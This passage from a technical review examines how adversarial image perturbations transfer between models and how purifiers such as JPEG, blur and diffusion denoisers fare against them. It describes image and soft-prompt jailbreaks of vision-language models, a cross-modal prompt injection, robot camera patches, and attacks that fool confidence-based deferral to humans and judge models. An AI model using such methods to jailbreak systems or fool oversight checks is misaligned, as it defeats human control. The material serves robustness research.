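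The strict limit probably explains much of the specificity. Schwarzer and colleagues note that an earlier team got audible perturbations to transfer between speech denoisers. The attacks also ran for 5,000 to 20,000 steps on one model and included nothing to encourage transfer. The denoising task itself does not seem to be the reason, because according to *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, perturbations made for one image denoiser transfer easily to others.

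These results are relevant to purifiers in another way, because many purifiers are denoising networks. Training a network to remove noise did not protect it against adversarial noise computed on that same network. Adding random noise to the input first helped somewhat, but only in amounts that also harmed normal performance. The attacker in this test did not know about the added noise.

### Image jailbreaks

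A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with harmful requests it would normally refuse. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for images that would do this for many different requests. The study used more than 40 open models, most of which had three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors, a small connector that converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself.

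Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images to jailbreak each of 30 vision-language models. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on and no other model. This was true even when another model shared the source model's vision encoder or language model, and safety training made no difference. They then optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

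Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one. This weakens a defence that Schwarzer and colleagues suggest for speech, combining several denoisers or switching between them at random. If the same holds for denoisers, an attacker who knows the set can optimise against all of them.

Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. Four models started from the same weights, and three of them trained on all of the first model's data plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the first model itself. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of only about 40 per cent on the same model after three passes, compared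 with about 30 per cent without an attack.

When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight such near-copies together, the resulting image worked almost as well on a ninth. But no image transferred to a model whose makers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, even though that model had started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues note that although they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, such images may still exist.

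### Attacks on a model's confidence

Some systems use a model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer or pass the question to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) perturbed images by up to 8/255 so that confidence fell on correct answers and rose on wrong ones, without changing a character of the answer. They measured the damage by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the fingerprinting tests. Here it measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

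The transfer tests used two source models and three sets of questions. On the source model, the attack lowered the AUROC of one confidence measure, the probability the model gives to its own answer, by 0.444 to 0.760. On the other models, the same images lowered it by at most 0.051, and usually by less than 0.03. Even the largest of these drops may mean little, because a random perturbation in a separate control raised the same AUROC by 0.054.

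The result covers one narrow kind of attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single model, and it had to reverse that model's confidence without changing its answer. A perturbation so closely fitted to one model would probably not work on others.

Another experiment used a second model to judge whether the first model's answer was right. Over twelve pairs of models, the judge's AUROC averaged 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images made to attack the first model. It fell below chance when the attacker had access to the judge, to 0.480 if the attacker could query the judge's score and 0.287 if the attacker had the judge's gradients.

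### A theorem about rotated representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation for such failures. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its representation (the list of numbers in a hidden layer) transfer only if the two models arrange their representations alike.

For example, suppose network A turns an input into two numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. Network B stores them as (b, −a) and outputs minus the second number, which is also a. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects their outputs equally. But adding (−1, 0) to the hidden layer lowers A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, because B stores b in the first position.

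In general, suppose the first network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a representation of the input x with H numbers and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The Qs cancel, so both networks compute the same function. Adding the same perturbation d directly to both representations changes the first output by w·d and the second by w·(Qd).

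The best attack of a given length on the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that reaches the second network is then

R = w·(Qw) / |w|² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, so R is positive half the time and negative half the time. Its average size is about

√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 512, the width of the last hidden layer in a ResNet-18, the formula gives 0.035. A representation attack that moves the first network's output by 1 typically moves the second's by about 0.035, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The formula is the same as in the linear example's comparison of an attack with random noise, with the hidden layer in place of the image.

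Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, but their formula gives a much slower fall. Four times as many dimensions only halve the typical effect. What does fall exponentially is the chance of keeping any fixed fraction of the effect. Their bound is

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2),

so with H = 512, fewer than one random rotation in 13,000 preserves a fifth of the effect.

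The theorem is correct, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Input attacks transfer perfectly because the two networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks do not. Nakkiran's perturbations were input attacks, and they almost never transferred. Representation attacks fail because Q is random, so we cannot infer from the theorem how differently real networks arrange their representations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

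### Tests of the theorem

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They optimised a single perturbation to make 20 images from one class be classified as another, applying it either at the pixels or at one of four hidden layers. Pixel perturbations worked as well, or nearly as well, on new networks as on the source network. Hidden-layer perturbations mostly failed to transfer, though some succeeded at the first layer, where the networks had presumably diverged less.

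The pixel result is less impressive because the perturbation budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If pixel values go from 0 to 1, the largest budget lets the attacker replace the whole image. If Gupta et al. first rescaled the pixels by their standard deviation, as is common, the smallest budget is still about 16/255, twice the usual limit. He et al. found that networks of this kind share most of their weaknesses at large budgets and few at small ones. The same budget is also not equivalent in a hidden layer, where typical values may be much larger or smaller than pixel values.

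For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are lists of learned vectors placed before the text as if they were words. In three groups of models with vectors of equal length, a soft prompt optimised to jailbreak one model, the source, rarely affected another. However, the attack's success on the source itself varied greatly between runs. When they instead used 13 versions of one Llama model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time, soft prompts transferred consistently and often worked as well as on the source.

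Their similarity measurements fit the theorem better than they point out. The average cosine between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. But on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations, some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. Such models seem to hold similar information in different directions, which is close to what the theorem assumes.

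In the last set of tests, text jailbreaks optimised on two vision-language models were tried on 14 others, with success rates ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model. The attacks used no images, so in effect they targeted only the language models.

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models while text jailbreaks succeeded. They treat text as the true input of a vision-language model and the image as a disturbance of the model's representation. This is hard to reconcile with their own theorem. Two models can receive the same image, and if they computed the same function of image and text, it would affect them equally. If an image jailbreak fails to transfer, the models therefore respond differently to that image, whether we call it an input or a disturbance.

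A narrower version of the claim, that the models diverge at the connector, has better support. Just after the connector, no two of the models they compared represented images similarly. When they skipped the vision encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. Divergence at the connector would also help explain the exception in the earlier experiment, where training the connector differently was enough to block transfer.

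### Attacks on the image encoder

Other perturbed images do work across vision-language models, including commercial ones. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on CLIP, a family of encoders trained to match images with captions, without using any complete vision-language model. They aimed to make the encoder misrepresent the objects in an image, so that a vision-language model would describe the image wrongly. A separate model then judged whether the description fitted the original image.

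Zhang and colleagues used one CLIP encoder for the open models in the table, but for the commercial models they used three and also varied the image during the attack.

| Target model | Its vision encoder | Encoders attacked | Descriptions judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | Same as source | 1 | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | Same as source | 1 | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | Different | 1 | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Different | 1 | 39.0% |
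| BLIP-2 | Different | 1 | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | Different | 1 | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 3 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 3 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Undisclosed | 3 | 66.8% |

The attack on the commercial models was stronger than the one on the open models, which is the only reason the commercial models look weaker. When the attack used a single encoder, its success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini was no more than about 20 per cent, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

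Some of the failures in the table may not have been caused by the attack, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the judge rejected descriptions of clean images. The weakest attacks they tested scored between 13 and 19 per cent on every open model except OpenFlamingo, so the background rate could be similar. A classification test that included clean images is more convincing. The attack raised GPT-4o's error rate on CIFAR-10 photographs from 2.2 to 32.0 per cent, and Gemini's from 8.0 to 31.8 per cent.

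The stated perturbation budget of 8/255 is an average, and the method allows larger changes to the objects named in the caption and smaller ones elsewhere. With the same limit for every pixel, success fell to 48.8 per cent on LLaVA, 31.2 on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4 on InternVL3. The best earlier attack, also under a uniform limit, reached 46.0, 31.4 and 31.6 per cent on the same models. Much of the improvement therefore comes from varying the limit across the image, though the older attack transfers too.

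To test how much the encoder matters, Zhang and colleagues kept LLaVA as the target and varied the source encoder. The attack success rate was 55.4 per cent with LLaVA's own encoder, 36.6 per cent with a smaller CLIP encoder and 34.2 per cent with SigLIP, which also learns from images and captions. With DINOv2, which learns from images alone, the rate dropped to 19.6 per cent, close to that of the weakest attacks. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where perturbations transferred more easily between architectures than between training methods.

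### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

The attacks differ most obviously in their goals. An encoder attack succeeds if the description is wrong in any way. A universal jailbreak has to make the model comply with a range of requests, and the attack on confidence has to reverse one signal while leaving everything else unchanged. Targeted attacks on image classifiers transfer much worse than untargeted ones, probably because their goals are also narrower. But the attack on speech denoisers only had to ruin the output in some way, and it transferred no better than the jailbreaks.

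None of these experiments varied the attack's goal while keeping everything else fixed. Gupta and colleagues list several ways in which the image attacks that other teams transferred successfully differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some of the successful attacks made meaningful changes to the image, some aimed only for generally toxic output, and some dealt with one request at a time. Gupta and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters most.

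Sharing an encoder helped attacks transfer considerably in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but not at all in Schaeffer and colleagues', probably because the attacks relied on different weaknesses. If an encoder represents a dog as a cat, any connector and language model that can use its output will pass the mistake on. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images through the encoder, connector and language model together, so the result could depend on how one connector translated the encoder's output. The attack would then fail to transfer to a model with the same encoder but a different connector.

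Alignment of representations is consistent with most of these results, including the transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model and the decline in that transfer as training continued. It is less useful for predicting transfer, because Schaeffer and colleagues could not say in advance which models were similar enough, and Gupta and colleagues describe their own similarity measures as heuristic.

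### Do perturbations that fail to transfer break easily?

A perturbation that stops working when the model changes may still survive simple image processing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by passing their perturbed images through five simple filters that the attacker did not know about. The table shows how much of the attack's control over one confidence measure remained, where 100 per cent means that the filter removed nothing, and how many of the model's answers the filter itself spoiled. Each cell gives the median over models and question sets, with the range in brackets.

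| Filter | Control that remained | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 48% (38–76%) | 17% (3–36%) |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 68% (49–90%) | 16% (2–38%) |
| Blur | 71% (53–97%) | 11% (2–17%) |
| Resizing and cropping | 78% (60–105%) | 8% (2–14%) |
| Fewer colour levels (4-bit) | 96% (72–103%) | 13% (4–27%) |

Even the best filter left about half of the attacker's control in place and spoiled a sixth of the answers. The transfer test used a different confidence measure, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but this attack clearly remained much more effective after filtering than after a change of model.

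The linear example helps explain this. Switching to another model replaces the weights w, and if the new weights point in an unrelated direction, the effect almost disappears. A filter leaves w unchanged and removes only part of d, and the rest still points in the direction the original model is sensitive to.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which averages the confidence score over many noisy copies of the image. For one model and question set, the AUROC was 0.808 on clean images, 0.784 under an attack computed without the smoothing, and 0.200 under an attack computed with it.

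## Filters and denoisers against attacks that ignore them

Much of the evidence for simple purifiers comes from tests against attacks that did not account for them. To judge this evidence, we need to know how a purifier changes an image and how a model behaves with a purifier in front of it.

### How the purifiers work

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. An ordinary image has 256 levels (8 bits), and rounding to 3 bits, as in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), leaves 8 levels about 36 apart. Rounding removes a change of 8 to a pixel value if the change is too small to move the value to another level. This works on handwritten digits, where most pixels are black or white and lie far from the rounding thresholds. In a photograph, values can lie anywhere between the thresholds, so a change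 of 8 moves about 22 per cent of them to the next level. Each of those values moves by 36, so the average change is still 8. The perturbation gets coarser but has about the same effect on a linear model. This may be why rounding to 4 bits barely weakened the attack on model confidence.

JPEG compression rounds frequencies instead of pixels. It usually separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns that range from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula for a single row of N values. The strength of pattern k is

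c(k) = λ(k) · Σ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N),

where λ(k) is a constant that keeps the overall length unchanged. JPEG does this for rows and columns, divides each strength by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies the steps back in. Steps are larger for finer patterns and for lower quality settings. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, they run from 10 to 121.

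JPEG mainly removes the fine detail in a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation changes every pixel in a block by 8 and is spread evenly over the 64 patterns, so that each pattern's strength changes by about 8. Most photographs contain very little of the finest patterns, so their strengths start near zero, and rounding in steps of about 100 returns them to zero. The strengths of coarse patterns vary over many steps, so the change to them survives on average, as it does in bit-depth reduction.

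Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging over a 3 × 3 square shrinks a change of 8 to about 2.7 if the perturbation's signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, but leaves it at 8 if the signs agree across the square. A median filter takes the middle value instead of the average. *MOAT* (2026), a defence for vision transformers, uses a median filter to remove perturbations concentrated in an area smaller than the filter's window.

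Adding random noise leaves the perturbation in the image. It helps if the attack depends on exact pixel values, or if a later step can remove the noise and the perturbation together. Learned denoisers are networks trained on pairs of perturbed and clean images. Many estimate the perturbation and subtract it, which works better the more closely new perturbations resemble those in the training set.

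### A purifier makes a new model

If f is the model and g is the purifier, the whole system computes f(g(x)), which is a different function of the image x from f(x). An attacker who computes a perturbation on f alone and uses it against the whole system is therefore carrying out a transfer attack, with f as the source and f(g(x)) as the target.

If perturbations are partly specific to their source model, some of those made for the classifier alone should fail when a filter is placed in front of it. This doesn't show that the combined system is robust, just as a classifier isn't shown to be robust when perturbations made for a different classifier fail on it. An attacker can compute, or at least estimate, the combined system's own gradient and use it to find new perturbations. The failure of the old ones is little evidence of how well the new ones would work.

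The linear example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a filter P keeps a quarter of the D dimensions and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking an image to half its width and height and then enlarging it again does roughly this. Suppose also that the weights w spread evenly over all dimensions. A perturbation d now shifts the score by

w·(Pd) = (Pw)·d,

so the filtered system is simply a linear model with weights Pw. These have a quarter of the squared length of w, and so half its length.

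The table gives all effects as a share of the original attack's effect on the bare model, for perturbations of equal length in 3,072 dimensions. The original perturbation points along w. Its effect is proportional to the squared length of Pw, so it falls to 25 per cent. An adaptive attacker points the perturbation along Pw instead and achieves an effect of 50 per cent.

| Perturbation | Effect without the filter | Effect with the filter |
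|---|---|---|
| Computed on the bare model | 100% | 25% |
| Recomputed through the filter | 50% | 50% |
| Random noise (typical size) | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The filter halves the effect of noise and quarters the effect of the old perturbation, which falls from 55 times the effect of noise to 28 times. A perturbation recomputed through the filter still has 55 times the effect of noise, so against an adaptive attacker, the filter makes the model less sensitive to noise and attacks by the same factor. Real attacks recover in a similar way. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), an attack on an AI agent that operates a computer succeeded 22.6 per cent of the time after JPEG compression and 41.3 per cent when recomputed through the compression.

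Whether the filter makes the system safer depends on how much of the image's evidence for the right class it keeps. If all of that evidence lies in the quarter that the filter keeps, an adaptive attacker needs a perturbation twice as long as without the filter. If the evidence is spread as evenly as the weights, and the threshold is at zero, the filter also cuts the score's distance from the threshold to a quarter. The old perturbation then works as well as before, and an adaptive attacker needs one only half as long.

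In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this second case in real classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4 per cent on ordinary images and 8.5 per cent on images already compressed with JPEG. They attribute the difference to compression moving images closer to the decision boundary. Their attacker acts after compression, so the experiment doesn't test JPEG as a purifier. Compression alone may also have caused some of the errors.

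### The case for fragility

Researchers have drawn two opposite conclusions about purifiers from the nature of perturbations. One is that perturbations are so delicate that almost any cleaning will break them. For example, *MOAT* argues that even slightly rescaling an image misaligns the perturbation with the patches into which a transformer divides the image.

Early tests seemed to support this view. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes work by Chuan Guo and colleagues, who cropped, rescaled and smoothed ImageNet photographs and rounded their pixel values. They found these steps surprisingly effective against the FGSM, DeepFool and C&W attacks, especially when the classifier had also trained on transformed images.

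Later measurements are more mixed. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested JPEG on a ResNet-152, using ImageNet photographs and attacks that ignored the purifier. JPEG lowered clean accuracy from 78.9 to 75.1 per cent. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Budget 1/255, no filter | Budget 1/255, JPEG | Budget 8/255, no filter | Budget 8/255, JPEG |
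|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.4% | 59.9% | 10.9% | 22.3% |
| PGD | 0.5% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 27.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 3.3% | 57.8% | 0.3% | 6.3% |

JPEG compression undoes most of the damage at the smallest budget. At 8/255, it recovers about a third of the accuracy against PGD but very little against MI-FGSM, which uses momentum and also transfers better between classifiers. We would expect this if filtering is a kind of transfer test.

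But the attacks that survive a filter are not always the ones that transfer to other networks. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) perturbed images so that a vision-language model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. On one set of photographs, the attack succeeded every time on its source model and on more than 90 per cent of images with four related models. JPEG compression reduced its success rate on the source model to 12.75 per cent, and random resizing and padding reduced it to 13.73 per cent. The attacks on model confidence, by contrast, survived JPEG fairly well but almost never transferred.

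In the linear example, a second model has weights v and a filtered model has weights Pw. A perturbation along w can line up well with either one and badly with the other. So a perturbation that is model-specific, in the sense that it doesn't transfer, may still survive a filter, and one that transfers well may not.

### Attacks on robots

Two studies from August 2026 got nearly opposite results with JPEG compression. Both attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, by placing a patch in the camera's view. Unlike a small perturbation, a patch covers only part of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount.

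Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a diffusion model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. They optimised each patch over many scenes and instructions, then counted how often the robot failed its task in simulation. Even with JPEG at quality 10, their strongest setting, the robot failed 90 per cent of the time with the OpenVLA model and 100 per cent with π0-FAST. With bit-depth reduction or added noise, it failed 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Without a patch, the failure rates were about 23 and 14 per cent. JPEG compression that heavy could cause some failures on its own, so the JPEG figures may overstate how much of the attack survived. JPEG at quality 10 and bit-depth reduction to 3 bits made the robots follow the attacker's chosen movement less consistently, mostly with OpenVLA.

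In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) directly optimised the pixels of a patch against a model called π0. The patch covered about 2 per cent of the robot's wrist-camera image and, without a filter, made nearly every task fail. JPEG compression at a quality of roughly 50 to 60 or below reduced the patch's success rate to between 0 and 12 per cent on three of the four sets of tasks.

The results probably differ because Han and colleagues' patches are smoother. Patches optimised pixel by pixel tend to contain a lot of fine texture, which JPEG removes, while the large smooth changes in a natural-looking picture are much larger than JPEG's rounding steps and survive. This is only a guess, because the two studies attacked different models. Neither result is much evidence about perturbations of 8/255, but together they rule out any general claim that compression does or doesn't stop input attacks.

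### Does denoising have to fail?

Niu and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, that a generic denoiser must fail because a perturbation isn't noise. They assumed a defender who knew the perturbation exactly and could remove a random share of it without changing the underlying image. With FGSM at 8/255, removing half of the perturbation barely helped. Removing 80 per cent raised accuracy only from 11 to 17 per cent, compared with 79 per cent on clean images. They conclude that perturbations are highly redundant and far more powerful than expected.

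A simpler explanation is that the attacker used a budget several times larger than needed. On a linear model, randomly removing 80 per cent of the entries of an FGSM perturbation leaves a fifth of its effect, as much as a complete FGSM perturbation with a budget of 1.6/255. The table above shows that FGSM at 1/255 already reduced this classifier's accuracy to 16.4 per cent, so the remaining fifth is about as harmful as a small attack should be. When the initial budget was only 1/255, removing 80 per cent of the entries helped much more and brought accuracy to within about 30 points of the clean figure. Accuracy also recovered faster under PGD than under FGSM, which fits Rossolini's finding that PGD tolerates dilution less well.

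A real denoiser must also work without knowing the perturbation. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) show that a denoiser's performance depends heavily on what it learns to remove. They trained several denoisers on 210,000 perturbed ImageNet photographs. Two learned to match the pixels of the clean image as closely as possible: an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow layer, and a U-net, which has extra connections that preserve detail. A third, with the same U-net design, learned to make the output of a classifier, Inception v3, on the denoised image match its output on the clean one. The table gives results for purifier-unaware attacks on Inception v3 at 16/255.

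| Denoiser | Average pixel distance from the clean image | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder, trained on pixels | 0.036 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net, trained on pixels | 0.016 | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| U-net, guided by the classifier | larger than with no denoiser | 69.2% | 76.2% |

Pixel distance is almost useless here for judging whether a denoiser has worked. The pixel-trained U-net brought attacked images to within 0.016 of the originals. It also moved clean images by 0.015, and the classifier still got 75.3 per cent of those right. Although the distances were similar, what remained of the attack still pointed in a harmful direction, and the later layers of the classifier amplified it.

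A denoiser trained on pixels gains no more from removing the part of d along w than from removing any other part of equal length. With guidance from the classifier, it gains more from removing the part along w. The guided U-net removed the harmful part but also added changes that pushed the image back towards the right class, so its output was further from the clean photograph than the attacked image was. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers more often suppress or redirect a perturbation than restore the model's original response.

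The denoiser guided by Inception v3 also helped a ResNet, which suggests that it does more than cancel weaknesses of Inception v3. Liao and colleagues put it in front of the ResNet without retraining the denoiser. On the same set of attacked images, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 38.4 to 71.7 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent for a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. On perturbations computed on Inception v4, which had played no part in training, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 48.6 to 72.7 per cent.

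So a correction learned with one classifier can carry over to another, at least for the perturbations in this test. These may have been unusually favourable, because the training set already contained attacks on a ResNet and Liao and colleagues computed every test perturbation wholly or partly on Inception networks. The ones that fooled the ResNet therefore probably relied largely on weaknesses it shares with those networks. The experiment does not show whether the borrowed denoiser would remove a perturbation of the kind Nakkiran produced, one that exploits a fault found only in the ResNet.

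Denoising can work against an attacker who ignores it. A system built on guided denoisers came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, against attacks submitted by other teams. But Liao and colleagues call some of their tests of guided denoisers "white-box", and concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word.

### Are perturbations high-frequency?

Blur and JPEG remove mostly fine detail, so their success depends on how much of a perturbation is fine detail. Many defences are based on the assumption that most of it is. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which presents a purifier that adapts its noise to different frequencies, supports this assumption by citing *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019).

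Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose content lies mostly in the low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated in low frequencies, much as photographs are. The linear example assumed the same even spread as in the ordinary network, so a blur that keeps a quarter of the frequencies would keep about a quarter of the squared length of such a perturbation.

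The training data also affect which frequencies matter. Maiya and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 responded most to the high-frequency part of a perturbation, while networks trained on ImageNet responded most to low and middle frequencies. They think early successes with blur and JPEG misled researchers, because many of those experiments used CIFAR-10. Researchers also had no fair way to test a filter that removes low frequencies, because such a filter removes most of what makes the object recognisable and so lowers accuracy whether or not it removes the attack.

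Maiya and colleagues saw similar patterns in several architectures and attribute them to the dataset alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD, then applied progressively weaker blurs that let through higher frequencies. With convolutional networks, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40 per cent, then fell to zero as the finer detail returned. With transformers, the attack already did noticeable damage through low and middle frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports a consistent pattern over three datasets and four models, but all four models were convolutional networks. The evidence best fits the conclusion of *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial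 Robustness* (2023) that the perturbation's spectrum depends on both the data and the model.

An attacker can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on a vision-language model with a budget of 8/255, and the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82 per cent when confined to high frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds perturbations through an image generator's decoder, which keeps them mostly low-frequency. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that the best ImageNet defences of the time were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models, which suggests that their apparent robustness was due to the choice of attacks used to test them.

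Niu and colleagues split PGD perturbations into four bands, each with a quarter of the dimensions: a coarse half-resolution version, and horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. At 8/255, removing the coarse band raised accuracy only to 2 per cent, and removing any one of the others left it at zero. When they kept only the diagonal detail of the perturbation, accuracy rose to 70 per cent. This classifier can evidently be fooled through several bands but is not very sensitive to the finest diagonal texture, so a filter that removes only that texture would achieve little.

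Low-frequency attacks often survive JPEG better. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), perturbations that resemble fog over satellite images kept more of their success at JPEG quality 50 than PGD and AutoAttack did. But frequency isn't the only factor, since JPEG still stopped most of the perturbations that Yang and colleagues computed with a penalty on high frequencies. Heavier filtering also does more damage to the image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but at lower qualities this damage outweighed the benefit.

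## What a diffusion purifier does to a perturbation

A diffusion purifier hides an image's detail under random noise and then fills in new detail, whereas blurring and JPEG compression remove detail by a fixed rule. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They argued that the noise washes out the perturbation and that the denoiser then recovers the clean image. Later measurements show that the output is some distance from the clean image, and that much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which random noise the purifier will use.

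### How DiffPure works

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model and leaves the classifier unchanged. It first shrinks the perturbed image x′ slightly and adds noise:

z = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · n.

Here n is bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value, a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level rises, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The purifier then removes the noise in small steps. At each step the diffusion model estimates the noise in the image, and the purifier subtracts a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The final image goes to the classifier.

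A diffusion model's full schedule runs from a clean image to pure noise. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs only the first tenth of it, to the point where a is about 0.9. The image keeps 95 per cent of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 255-step brightness scale, five times the usual perturbation budget of 8.

Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first says that the distributions of clean and perturbed images grow more alike as noise increases. This is true of any two sets of images, including cats and dogs, which is why more noise also drowns the content. The second limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. With probability as close to 1 as desired, the distance is at most

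|d| + √(1/a − 1) · C₁ + ½ ln(1/a) · C₂,

where |d| is the length of the perturbation, C₁ depends on the number of dimensions and the chosen probability, and C₂ depends on the diffusion model. The last two terms grow with the noise. The limit is lowest when the purifier adds no noise at all, and then it equals |d|. The theorem therefore warns against too much noise, but never promises that purification brings an image closer to the original.

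The noise level has to be a compromise, and Nie and colleagues found that the best level was low for most attacks. *LoRID* (2024) shows that too much noise changes the image. Images purified from step 200 of the noise schedule kept their content, while those purified from step 500 differed from the originals.

### How much the noise hides

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured these changes on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD perturbations at 8/255 had an average length of 1.08. After the purifier added noise, the images were at a distance of 8.98 from the clean originals, so the noise was much longer than the perturbation.

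As in the linear example, however, nearly all of the noise lies in irrelevant directions. Its typical size along any single direction is only about 0.16, while the perturbation, after the slight shrinking, still has a length of 1.02, more than six times as much. Someone who knew the perturbation's direction could easily detect it in the noisy image. For the noise to be as large as the perturbation along that direction, a would have to fall to about 0.18. The image would then keep only 42 per cent of its contrast, under noise nearly three times as strong as DiffPure's. At the usual noise level, removing a full-budget perturbation therefore depends mostly on the denoiser.

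### Purified images lie further from the originals

Liu and Wei found that the denoiser moved perturbed images farther from the clean ones. Purification raised the average distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any pixel value from 0.03 to 0.32. Visual similarity to the clean image, on a scale where identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

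The purifier treated random noise in almost the same way. Images with added noise of length 1.00 were at a distance of 3.60 from the originals after purification. Purification brought images closer to the originals only when the initial change was much larger. For example, it reduced a distance of 16.1 to 9.3.

The claim that purified images return to the distribution of natural images is better supported. Liu and Wei tested it with FID, a score that compares two sets of images by their statistics, and found that purification brought the perturbed set closer to the clean one. But this does not explain robustness. In a version of the purifier that skips the initial noise, increasing the number of denoising steps from 20 to 150 worsened FID from 0.150 to 0.201 but raised robust accuracy from 3.5 to 43.0 per cent against an attacker who knew the random draws.

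A large distance from the original does not prove that the perturbation is still there, either. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues also moved images further from the originals while restoring most of the classifier's accuracy. It helps to split the final difference into two parts, using the same random draws throughout:

purified x′ − x = (purified x − x) + (purified x′ − purified x).

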